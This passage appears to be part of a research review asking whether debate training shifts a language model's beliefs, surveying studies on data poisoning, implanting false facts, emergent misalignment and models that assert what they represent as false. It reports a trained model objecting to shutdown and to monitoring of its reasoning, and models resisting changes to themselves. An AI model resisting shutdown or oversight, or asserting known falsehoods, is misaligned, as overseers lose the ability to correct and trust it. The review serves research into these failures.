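Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. A spread still appeared between the two ratings, and the later choice can't have caused it. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, and that spread also occurs in blind-choice experiments, where the choice can't reveal a preference. The blind-choice results support a real effect of choosing, but the amnesia study used neither control, so Chen and Risen's objection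 still applies to it.

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, added this control and separated remembered from forgotten choices. Participants rated some items, such as holiday destinations, before and after choosing, and rated others twice before choosing, as the control. Subtracting the spread in the control order from the spread in the usual order leaves any real effect of choice.

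Among 20 healthy young adults, the usual order produced more spread than the control order for remembered choices (p = 0.005), but not for forgotten ones (p = 0.6). *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) had already found this link between memory and spread. The new study also scanned participants' brains during the second rating. For remembered choices, the left hippocampus, which helps people recall events, was more active in the usual order than in the control order.

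Chammat and colleagues then tested 12 patients with memory loss from mild cognitive impairment. Like Lieberman's patients, they showed a large spread in the usual order. But for choices they had forgotten, the spread was no larger than in the control order. A Bayesian comparison favored no effect over an effect by a factor of 4.4.

This undermines the earlier result, but it doesn't prove that memory causes the change. Nobody assigned choices at random to be remembered or forgotten, and people may remember the choices they thought about most, which could also be the ones that changed their preferences. A participant who had forgotten a choice could also guess it from what she now liked. If her preference had shifted, she would probably guess correctly, and the choice would count as remembered. Chammat and colleagues reduced this problem with a stricter criterion that also used participants'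 own reports of remembering, and the link between memory and preference change remained. Their patients had milder amnesia than Lieberman's, so the study is not an exact replication.

If Chammat and colleagues are right, people change their ratings when they recall an earlier choice and try to be consistent with it. They cite an experiment in which researchers misled people about which face they had chosen, and the participants came to prefer the face they thought they had picked. A model in a new conversation has no earlier choice to be consistent with, so where choices are concerned, the objection now looks stronger than it did in 2001.

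Advocacy may leave more in memory than choosing does. Picking a holiday destination takes a moment and may leave little except the memory of having picked it. The student who argues for free buses spends two evenings finding reasons, and those reasons could affect her opinion even after she has forgotten where they came from. Chammat and colleagues say that researchers still need to examine the role of memory in the essay experiments.

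### Repetition changes a model without leaving a record

People also rate a false statement as truer after they have encountered it several times, even when they know the right answer. This illusory truth effect doesn't require them to have argued for anything. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used it as inspiration for an experiment on language models in *Layer of Truth*, but they don't claim that the processes in people and models are equivalent.

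They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and continued their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The new texts concerned 52 well-known facts and came in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and so on. Some stated the truth and others a plausible falsehood, for example that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. The researchers measured the model's preference between the two answers as:

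ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

If the model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.2, ΔLL is 1.10. If training swaps the two probabilities, ΔLL becomes −1.10. The researchers also recorded which answer the model wrote.

When 10 percent of the training texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. With half of the texts false, the figure was 27 to 33 percent, and with 90 or 100 percent false, it exceeded 55 percent. (The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which the detailed results don't support.) The share of answers that matched neither option stayed fairly stable, so the models mostly replaced right answers with false ones.

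The change carried over to differently worded questions and, more weakly, to questions in Russian. Early in training, models could justify their false answers coherently. One said that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, these explanations broke down into loops and fragments while the false answers remained, which suggests that the heavy training had damaged the models in other ways.

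It is less clear whether the poisoned models had lost the true facts. Churina and colleagues estimated which answer each layer of the network favored. For the fastest animal, one model favored "cheetah" over "tiger" until layer 26, then switched to "tiger". Replacing the activations in one late layer with those of an unpoisoned model restored up to 56.8 percent of the correct preferences. This locates the change but doesn't show that the poisoned model still had the right answer, because the replacement activations came from a model that did.

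The result of this experiment does not depend on the model remembering that it read the false texts. Each update moved the weights a little, and together the updates changed the answers. Similarly, part of the account of human belief change is that repetition has a lasting effect whether or not the person recalls each occasion.

*Layer of Truth* shows that weight updates can overturn a known fact through repetition, but ordinary debate training uses far less repetition and applies it in both directions. Over 12,000 steps of four texts each, a model in the experiment saw roughly 900 texts per fact. When a model trained only on falsehoods, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, or some 80 texts per fact. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters trained on 12 speeches per question in each round of DPO, six for each side, and the loss compared speeches that asserted the same answer. The false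 texts in *Layer of Truth* also carried no instruction to defend a side.

### Can a model tell what training has done to it?

A model without memories of its training might still notice its effects. Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that fine-tuned models could describe behavior they had learned from examples, without being trained to describe it or seeing the examples in the prompt. If a debater could likewise tell that it tends to argue for "money", it might treat this tendency as evidence of what it thinks, as Bem supposed people do with their own actions.

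Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, investigated how little has to change inside a model for it to become aware of its own behavior. They trained open models to choose risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to steer a user into saying a secret word. Then they asked the models questions such as whether they preferred risk or safety and whether they wrote secure code.

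Instead of changing all the weights, they added a small trainable part to one layer. If x is the layer's input and W its original weights, the output becomes:

h = Wx + α(Ax)B

A and B are the trained parts and α is a constant. Ax is a single number, so training can only add more or less of one fixed direction, B, to the model's activations. In a further test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and added a fixed vector optimized to make the trained behavior more likely. The table shows how often the models' answers described the behavior correctly.

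| Trained behavior | Small change to the weights | Added vector only |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 61% |

A single fixed vector reproduced the self-descriptions about as well as training did, though it can hardly contain a record of separate training examples. The self-descriptions therefore probably reflected a present tendency rather than a memory of how the models acquired it. This fits the results of *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when researchers changed the behavior.

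Each vector was also specific to one behavior. A vector for risky gambles produced few correct descriptions of insecure code, and vice versa, with rates between 10 and 22 percent. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt a persona for each context without any general self-awareness.

The gambles may have an even simpler explanation. A vector that makes risky choices more likely may also make the word "risk" more likely in many contexts, including an answer about the model's preferences. Bozoukov and colleagues' example questions are all about the model itself. Asking the same model what a cautious stranger prefers would help show whether it was describing itself or was just more likely to say "risk".

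A debater can describe itself accurately without changing its beliefs. If it was trained on both sides of every question, it might correctly report that it argues for whatever answer it is told to defend, but that is not evidence about the family's motive.

Repetition can therefore leave a lasting change in a model, as it does in people. But none of these experiments shows a model recalling a training speech as something it once said, or revising its opinion because of such a memory. A developer could put the old speeches into the prompt to stand in for the memory, but any resulting shift would be an in-context effect, like GPT-4o's higher rating of Putin after writing its essay.

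## Training a model on first-person replies that express one belief

Bem thought people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they say. If something similar happens in training, a model trained only on first-person remarks that express a belief should also give answers that fit the belief on topics the remarks never mention. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, although they started from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. In that model, a core belief about oneself shapes many kinds of response. Someone who believes she is incapable may think "I'll mess this up" when she gets a new task, avoid hard jobs, remember her failures and put her successes down to luck.

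Wu and colleagues trained models on only one of these kinds of response, the immediate thought, and tested them on the others. If a model merely learned the wording, its other responses would change in no particular direction. If it learned a gloomy tone, its other responses would express all negative beliefs more often. If it acquired something that works like the belief, they would move toward that belief more than toward any other.

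### A late bus and six beliefs

The beliefs formed three pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. To build the training data, the researchers combined 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, with questions about a person's immediate reaction, which made 343 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a short reply expressing each of the six beliefs, and a neutral one. In an invented example, the "incapable" reply to the late bus might be "I can't even plan a simple trip" and the "capable" reply "I'll find another way there". Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the replies.

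The ten open models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 1.7 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers kept each model's original weights fixed and trained six adapters (small sets of additional weights), one for each belief. They used the standard supervised loss and made at most eight passes through the replies. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counselor.

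For the test, clinicians wrote 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis used the 60 situations that called for something the training questions had not: a description of oneself, a rule for living, a way of coping, something noticed or remembered, or an explanation of an event. Nine clinically trained raters, who weren't told which belief each reply was meant to express, matched 79.5 percent of all the replies to the intended belief, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

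The models did not write anything in this test. For a reply r of n tokens in context c, the researchers computed the average log probability per token:

S(r | c) = (1/n) Σ log p(r_t | c, r_<t)

The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they are long. Suppose the "worthy" reply scores −2.0 and the "incapable" one −2.2, so the model chooses "worthy". If training raises the "incapable" reply to −1.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the choice switches. The measure counts switches, so a small change in probability can count as much as a large one.

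Before training, each belief's share of the choices averaged 16.7 percent because there were six options. After training, the trained belief's share was 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rise was 22.0 points, so the trained belief was chosen in about 23 of the 60 situations, up from about 10. The share rose in all ten models and for all five kinds of statement, and the rise was usually largest for descriptions of oneself and rules for living.

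### Simpler explanations

Any fine-tuning might change the choices, so Wu and colleagues also trained three of the models on the neutral replies. This alone raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, so comparing only with the untrained model would have been misleading for that belief. But in every training run, all three models chose each belief more often with that belief's adapter than with the neutral adapter.

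Shared wording explains little of the result. None of the 576 test replies appeared in the training data, and only 1.7 percent shared a run of five words with it. The shift was larger where the test reply resembled the training replies more closely than the five alternatives did, but it was still 15 points in the third of situations where this difference in resemblance was smallest.

General negativity or positivity explains more, but not everything. When a trained model chose a reply with the same tone as its training, that reply expressed the trained belief 46 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if only tone mattered. The exception was "unlovable", where training raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. The clinicians also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

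Another check weakens the case that the models acquired a belief. The researchers measured how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something." and subtracted that score from the reply's score in the test situation. This removes any increase that training produces regardless of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 6.1 points of the shift remained, and this remainder no longer favored the trained belief over others with the same tone. So most of the effect was a general rise in the probability of replies expressing the belief. A person's core belief can also affect everything she says, but according to Beck's theory it should show more in some situations than in others. The expression of a belief about a story should depend even more on the question. If training made a debater more likely to mention money after any prompt, that alone would not mean it had come to believe that money is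 the family's motive.

### The same sentences from another speaker

The experiment most relevant to assigned speeches varied who was supposed to be speaking. Wu and colleagues trained three models on the same sentences in four formats: the model's own replies in the conversation, the thoughts of somebody called Sam, entries in the model's own thought record, and examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the shift toward the trained belief in percentage points.

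| Format of the training sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the sentences to Sam left 75 to 81 percent of the effect, and the worksheet left 51 to 61 percent. Training reduced the prediction error on unseen examples by similar amounts in all four formats, so the smaller effects were not simply due to the models learning less. Qwen3-8B learned the worksheet best but shifted least after training on it.

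Debate speeches are in the format that had the largest effect. In Arnesen and colleagues' supervised stage, the model learned to produce other authors' speeches as its own output. Labeling the speeches as somebody else's might have reduced any carry-over, but these results suggest that labeling would not have prevented it.

The label itself may not have made the difference. The test asked the model to reply in conversation, so training on its own replies matched the test more closely than training on a worksheet did. By the earlier reasoning, K, the similarity of the two prompts in the model's gradients, may have been larger as a result.

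The researchers also mixed other replies into the training data for the three negative beliefs. Neutral replies made the effect less specific to the target belief, and replies expressing the other two negative beliefs reduced its specificity by a further 6.2 points. Part of this difference arises because the measure subtracts the shift toward those other two beliefs, which training on them increases. The experiment never mixed "incapable" replies with "capable" ones, as arguing both sides of a question would, so it can't show whether their effects would cancel.

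### Models that say "I don't know"

Training on replies about late buses also affected answers to factual questions. Wu and colleagues predicted that the "incapable" models would say "I don't know" more often than the "capable" ones. They took 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and added "I don't know" as an option. The table shows the average probability of choosing "I don't know", using only questions that both versions had answered correctly without that option.

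| Model | "Incapable" | "Capable" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

Without the extra option, the two versions' accuracy differed by about two points at most. Only four of the 343 "incapable" training replies contained the phrase "I don't know", so the models had not just copied it.

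Some of the "incapable" version's correct choices may have been lucky guesses, so its greater reluctance to give those answers suggests a loss of candor but doesn't establish it. The models got only 52 to 65 percent of the questions right, and a model that slightly prefers the correct option may be candid when it says it doesn't know. The ratio also compares two trained versions, so the "capable" model may have become too reluctant to admit doubt. If training left both versions equally uncertain, at least one of them reports its uncertainty inaccurately. Nobody measured that uncertainty with a probe, so it may have changed too.

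In debate, the risk is probably on the "capable" side. Speeches for an assigned side usually sound confident, and a model trained on them might say "I don't know" less often about questions unrelated to any debate. The model would then be less candid, even if its view of every debated question stayed the same. Training it to argue both sides would not cancel this effect, just as it would not cancel the habit of omitting doubts.

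The other effects on behavior were less consistent. "Worthless" models stated their own needs less often than "worthy" ones, as predicted. But of 17 measures, only this one and the "I don't know" measure clearly followed the prediction in every set of models. Several others, including how confident the models said they were, changed after training on any negative belief. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavorable splits in a negotiation more often, the opposite of the prediction.

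When the researchers removed the counseling prompt, or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, 44 to 88 percent of the shift in its questionnaire answers remained. So changing the role does not undo the training, but the model was still answering the same questionnaire. A debater that has to answer a plain question changes both its role and its task.

Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompts of untrained models, as a single sentence or a description of a person, sometimes with example replies. This reproduced the behavioral effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The exceptions were two tasks in Qwen3-8B. On one of them, "I don't know", training produced a gap of 15.8 points and the prompts at most 2.2. So for the most part, the models could already act like a person who feels incapable, and training made them do it without being asked.

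### Inferring a belief from one's own speech

The results in some ways resemble self-perception. The models' answers shifted most when the training sentences were their own replies. Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgments of Sam more than their judgments of themselves, and training on their own replies did the reverse, as one would expect if speech counts as evidence about the speaker.

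But the thought record fits this explanation poorly. Its first-person thoughts supposedly belonged to the model, yet they had less effect than thoughts attributed to Sam. They should have had more effect if the model was drawing conclusions about itself from its own thoughts. The models also changed their judgments of Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data, by nearly as much as their judgments of themselves. A woman who concludes that she is incapable from her reaction to a late bus has no reason to think the same of Jordan. And GPT-4o had written all the "own" replies, so the models were trained on text placed where their replies normally go and had no behavior of their own to observe.

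Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that requires no self-observation. In learning to predict human text, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on a reply then makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In Bayesian terms, each reply y_i to a prompt x_i multiplies the odds that the character is incapable rather than capable:

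odds after = odds before × Π [P(y_i | x_i, incapable) / P(y_i | x_i, capable)]

Suppose the odds that the character is incapable start at 1 to 9, and each reply is 1.5 times as likely to come from an incapable character as from a capable one. After ten such replies, the odds are about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 87 percent. An assigned speech may be much weaker evidence. If the prompt orders a speech for "money", a character who believes in that motive and one who doesn't will both write it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Bem's observers made a similar allowance for the student who received $20.

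The trained model behaves as if it had reached the conclusion the formula describes, but no training step has to compute the formula. A gradient step that makes an "incapable" reply more likely will also strengthen whatever internal features such replies share with other things an incapable character would say. The model learned those connections from human text.

Wu and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shared feature. For each belief, they measured how training had changed the activations in the 12 test situations that asked for an immediate thought. They then added this change as a fixed direction to the activations of an untrained model. The model's choices on the other kinds of statement moved toward the belief by up to 13.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 5.8 and 7.5 in two other models, or 30 to 60 percent of the effect of training. The untrained model had never produced the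 replies, so it could not have inferred the belief from them.

Other kinds of training have produced similar results. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that many surprising effects of fine-tuning arise because the adapter in effect adds one constant direction, which steers the model toward a general concept. Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced models' self-descriptions with vectors. Wu and colleagues' direction accounts for only part of the shift, so something else contributes, but their results contain no evidence that it is self-observation.

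Other beliefs about the self also spread to untrained topics. *Consciousness Cluster* describes training GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings. The model then sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down and objected to having its reasoning monitored, although neither topic was in the training data. Two open models shifted less. Telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious generally produced much stronger shifts than training did, which again suggests that the model already associated these views with being conscious. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models trained on statements about their identity rejected changes to themselves more often, but the experiment tested only answers to hypothetical scenarios.

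A stricter test of self-perception would have to show that a model's view of itself depends on what that particular model has done. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) explains why this is hard. It found that after models were trained to predict their own behavior, their self-reports on one test became more accurate. But training had also made the models more typical, so the average behavior of other models predicted theirs better too. Only improvement beyond that could count as knowledge specific to the model. One Llama model changed so much during training that its self-reports partly described its earlier behavior.

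### From "I am incapable" to a disputed question

Before training, no belief dominated any model's choices, and in six of the ten models the most common belief changed with the system prompt, so an adapter for "incapable" had little existing belief to overcome. The models were like a student who has never thought about bus fares, whereas a capable debater already has a view of the story. Wu and colleagues did not test how their models respond to contrary evidence or whether the beliefs survive a long conversation. All the training replies were synthetic, and the supervised loss resembles the first stage of Arnesen and colleagues' training but not the later comparison of speeches.

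An experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a disputed question. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write short stories about people. In 6,000 stories, one character defended a position in moral philosophy while another asked questions and sometimes objected. The advocate gave priority either to future generations or to people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked each advocate to an elite or a less prestigious university. The researchers then tested the model in its normal role as an assistant, asking it open questions about moral priorities and having it choose between fictional charities.

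| Training stories | Open answers favoring the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite advocates favor the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite advocates favor the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The model moved toward the elite advocates' position, although it had only written lines for fictional people and had been exposed to both sides. *Story Imprinting* attributes this shift to similarity between the assistant and the advocates. In other experiments, the assistant took on more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and the model's internal representation of the assistant may be closer to its representation of elite university graduates. The shift complicates the persona selection model, because a story about a character named Nikhil in a Yale sweatshirt gives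 no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. In debate training, copies of one model argue both sides, so neither side should have a lasting advantage from similarity to the assistant.

Training on balanced sides can still shift a model's answers. In the row with randomly assigned universities, the stories also had advocates for both positions, and nothing made one kind more like the assistant. The open answers hardly changed, but the probability of choosing the future-focused charity rose by 53 points. In other experiments, the researchers saw similar shifts after training on neutral stories, so the change may have little to do with the arguments. Researchers who tested debaters only with forced-choice questions could mistake such a shift for a change of belief. They would also need to ask open questions and compare the debaters with a model trained on neutral text in the same format.

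## Training a model to assert what it represents as false

Half of a debater's speeches may defend a wrong answer, and a capable model will often represent that answer as false while it writes them. Smith and colleagues point out that supervised fine-tuning shapes what a model does and not necessarily what it believes, so training on such speeches could change the model's belief or only what it says. Researchers have produced both outcomes by training models on false facts. In the most direct comparison so far, models that still represented the truth while asserting a falsehood behaved worse on unrelated questions than models that came to believe the falsehood.

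### How deep a trained belief can go

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained on a false fact believes it or only repeats it. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

They tested whether the model used this fact in its reasoning by having it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. If the model had only memorized a sentence, that sentence should not affect its maintenance estimate. They also tested whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against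 the claim over four turns. Finally, they checked whether a truthfulness probe trained on ordinary facts classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false.

A persuasive system prompt made the model use the false facts in related tasks, but the model often dropped them when challenged. A method that edits individual facts directly in the weights did badly on most tests. The most effective method trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After this training, the model used most of the facts in related tasks and defended them in argument, sometimes citing details from the invented world.

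The standard probe could not distinguish deep beliefs from shallow ones. It classified most of the false facts as true after the model was trained on documents, but it did the same when the facts came only from a prompt, even though the prompted model gave them up under pressure.

Training was less effective at instilling false facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before training accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in success between facts on most measures.

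A stricter search also distinguished most implanted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then looked for a single direction in its activations that separated true from false statements, even on facts they had left out of the search. It missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Being able to separate the false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the direction may have reflected that difference.

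Debate training resembles the less effective versions of this method. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic conversations, training on both the user's and the assistant's messages worked as well as training on documents. The standard practice of training only on the assistant's replies implanted the facts less well, and debaters likewise train only on their own speeches. Models typically began to adopt a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' debaters saw only a few speeches per question. So a debater that starts out sure that the family are missionaries will probably keep that belief, and any change is more likely to appear in what it says.

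If debate training implanted a false belief, telling the model to think harder might not remove it. Qwen3-32B kept its implanted beliefs at about the same rate however long it reasoned, up to 1,200 tokens, and rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early.

### False facts that the prompt supplies

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe whatever false fact its prompt contained. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a special tag before it. Then they put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

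Part of this rise comes from a change in what the model discloses. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it almost always said where the fact came from, which counted as a failure. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to penalize such mentions, and they warn that this could teach a model to stop citing the prompt without changing how much it believes the facts.

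They therefore also looked at the activations, using a tool that translates a model's intermediate states into words. When the tag contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often in the original model, but in the trained model they came up no more than they did for true facts. By this measure the trained model had a real belief, but the belief was weaker in conversation, where the model gave way under push-back more easily than models trained on documents about one fact.

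Training had changed how the model treated a line in its prompt. Thousands of debates might similarly train a model to represent money as the true motive whenever it is instructed to defend "money". Whether it would also do so without the instruction may depend on the learning rate. At the lowest of three learning rates, Sutradhar and Roger's model treated the false facts as true only when the tag contained them. At the two higher rates, it also did so without the tag.

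### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on bad answers can also change unrelated behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Such broad bad behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect.

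The effect also appeared when a grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, so a model can become misaligned without copying bad replies. The second stage of debate training also uses a reward, but it compares a debater's speech with other speeches for the same assigned side, whereas the o3-mini grader favored wrong answers over right ones.

Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so these experiments leave open whether falsehood alone is enough.

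### Harmless errors, from slight to absurd

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained models on harmless errors. They collected arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking questions and questions about the rules of sports. A model wrote wrong answers, then rewrote each one three times to make it more wrong. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a model answered Madrid at the lowest level, London at the middle one and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at the highest.

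The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level and another on correct answers. They then gave the copies two sets of unrelated questions, one from Betley and colleagues and the other from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4 percent of the answers were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, the share exceeded 60 percent, with little loss of general ability.

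In each of the other subjects too, the less the model had believed the trained answers before training, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on AISI's. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller Qwen model and with Google's Gemma 4.

They also compared three readings of what the trained models took to be true, using new questions on the same subjects.

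| Reading after training | As the training answers became more wrong |
|---|---|
| Answers the model wrote | They matched the wrongness of the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | They still favored the true answer |
| Truthfulness probe | It separated true answers from wrong ones less and less |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities internal inconsistency, and suggest that it produces the misalignment. If the multiple-choice probabilities show what the models believe, the models still believed the truth but stopped stating it. If the probe shows what they believe, training changed their beliefs, most of all in the models that misbehaved most. The disagreement could also mean that training made one of the two measures unreliable.

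According to Smith and colleagues, a person's actions can show which of two contradictory statements she believes, but a model that only converses takes no actions apart from its statements, so it is harder to tell which one it believes.

### Twelve facts and the belief that survives

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, because many developers make such updates, while few would train a model to say that the Eiffel Tower floats. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that Qwen3.6-27B clearly represented as true before training, including the result of the Brexit referendum and facts about Pluto and the largest ocean.

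For each fact, the researchers produced two sets of false answers to the same kinds of question. For the "instructed" set, a prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly based on a given claim, such as that Remain won the referendum, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. For the "immersive" set, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Answers based on the true outcome served as a control. The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and the answers.

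They measured belief with a truthfulness probe. The margin between the true and false versions of a fact is:

m = [mean(true) − mean(false)] / s

Here mean(true) and mean(false) are the average scores for statements of the true and false versions of a fact, and s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by s makes margins comparable across facts. In an invented example, statements that Leave won average 1.4 before training, statements that Remain won average −0.4, and s is 0.6, so the margin is 3. If training moves the averages to 0.9 and 0.3, the margin falls to 1, and the model still represents the truth more strongly than the falsehood. If training moves them to 0.2 and 0.8, the margin is −1, and the model represents the falsehood more strongly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the margin after training the surviving belief in the true fact.

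After training on instructed answers, every model asserted its false fact, but the models differed in how strongly they still represented the true one. Models that represented it more strongly tended to give more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on AISI's.

With only 12 facts, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.93. The Pluto model was also an exception, because it was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report the same 0.96 with Pluto excluded, so the main result probably excludes it too.

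Immersive answers caused less misalignment than instructed ones for 11 of the 12 facts. The difference held for all 12 on Betley's questions alone, while on AISI's the two versions caused equal misalignment for a fact about mitochondria. The difference was large for some facts, including the one about Pluto, and almost disappeared for others. Most models trained on immersive answers ended with a margin below zero, meaning they had come to believe the false fact.

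Checking the training data for harmful content would not have revealed the problem. A safety classifier and a GPT-4o judge each flagged at most about 2 percent of the answers in any false-fact dataset, but 76 to 99 percent of openly bad medical and financial advice.

### Dissonance in reverse

In dissonance theory, a change of attitude removes the conflict between what a person thinks and what they said. In the single-fact experiment, a model could still represent a statement as false after being trained to assert it, and the models in which this conflict persisted most also misbehaved the most.

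A model need not resolve such a conflict. The supervised loss does not measure what the model represents as true, so it can fall almost to zero while the model still represents the sentence it asserts as false. Immersive answers may change the belief because they are consistent with each other, and the model can predict all of them by representing Remain as the winner. With instructed answers, it can instead learn to answer wrongly on that subject.

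If a debater's belief stays stable through training, that is no evidence that the debater will report it honestly. A coach who worried about a student's opinions would be relieved to find that she still doubted free buses. Similarly, a developer who probed a debater after training and found that it still represented the missionaries as the right answer would have some evidence that training had not given it a false belief. But if debaters behave like the models trained on instructed answers, the ones whose beliefs moved least could be the ones whose reports are least trustworthy.

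The misalignment questions mainly reveal malicious or otherwise alarming answers, so they don't measure candor directly. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measures it more directly. It fine-tuned open models on misaligned examples, then compared what a model said with what it appeared to believe, for instance when it called a product healthy against its own belief.

A false statement in these tests may be part of a role the model is playing, and may reveal little about how candid the model is when someone asks it a plain question. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from one of the same benchmarks, in which a secret service agent has a reason to lie to the president. Gemini described the agent's posture and calm expression before the false reply, as if it were writing fiction.

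### Does the conflict cause the misalignment?

In the experiment with five levels of error, the model found statements less believable the more wrong they were. For example, placing the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is more absurd than placing it in Madrid, and a model also finds it less believable. Either property could have caused the misalignment. Researchers could separate them by training on true statements that the model represents as false, and on popular misconceptions that it shares.

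The single-fact experiment separates the two only in part. Instructed and immersive answers assert the same false claim, so the falsity of the claim can't explain why one set does more damage. But the answers differ in other ways. A simple word-count classifier told the two sets apart 89 percent of the time, although it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. The instructed answers also scored higher on sycophancy, as measured from the untrained model's activations, for all seven facts the researchers examined. The instruction to assert a falsehood may therefore have left traces in the answers after the researchers removed it. Misalignment also rose more slowly with surviving belief for immersive answers, so the measured belief can't be the only cause.

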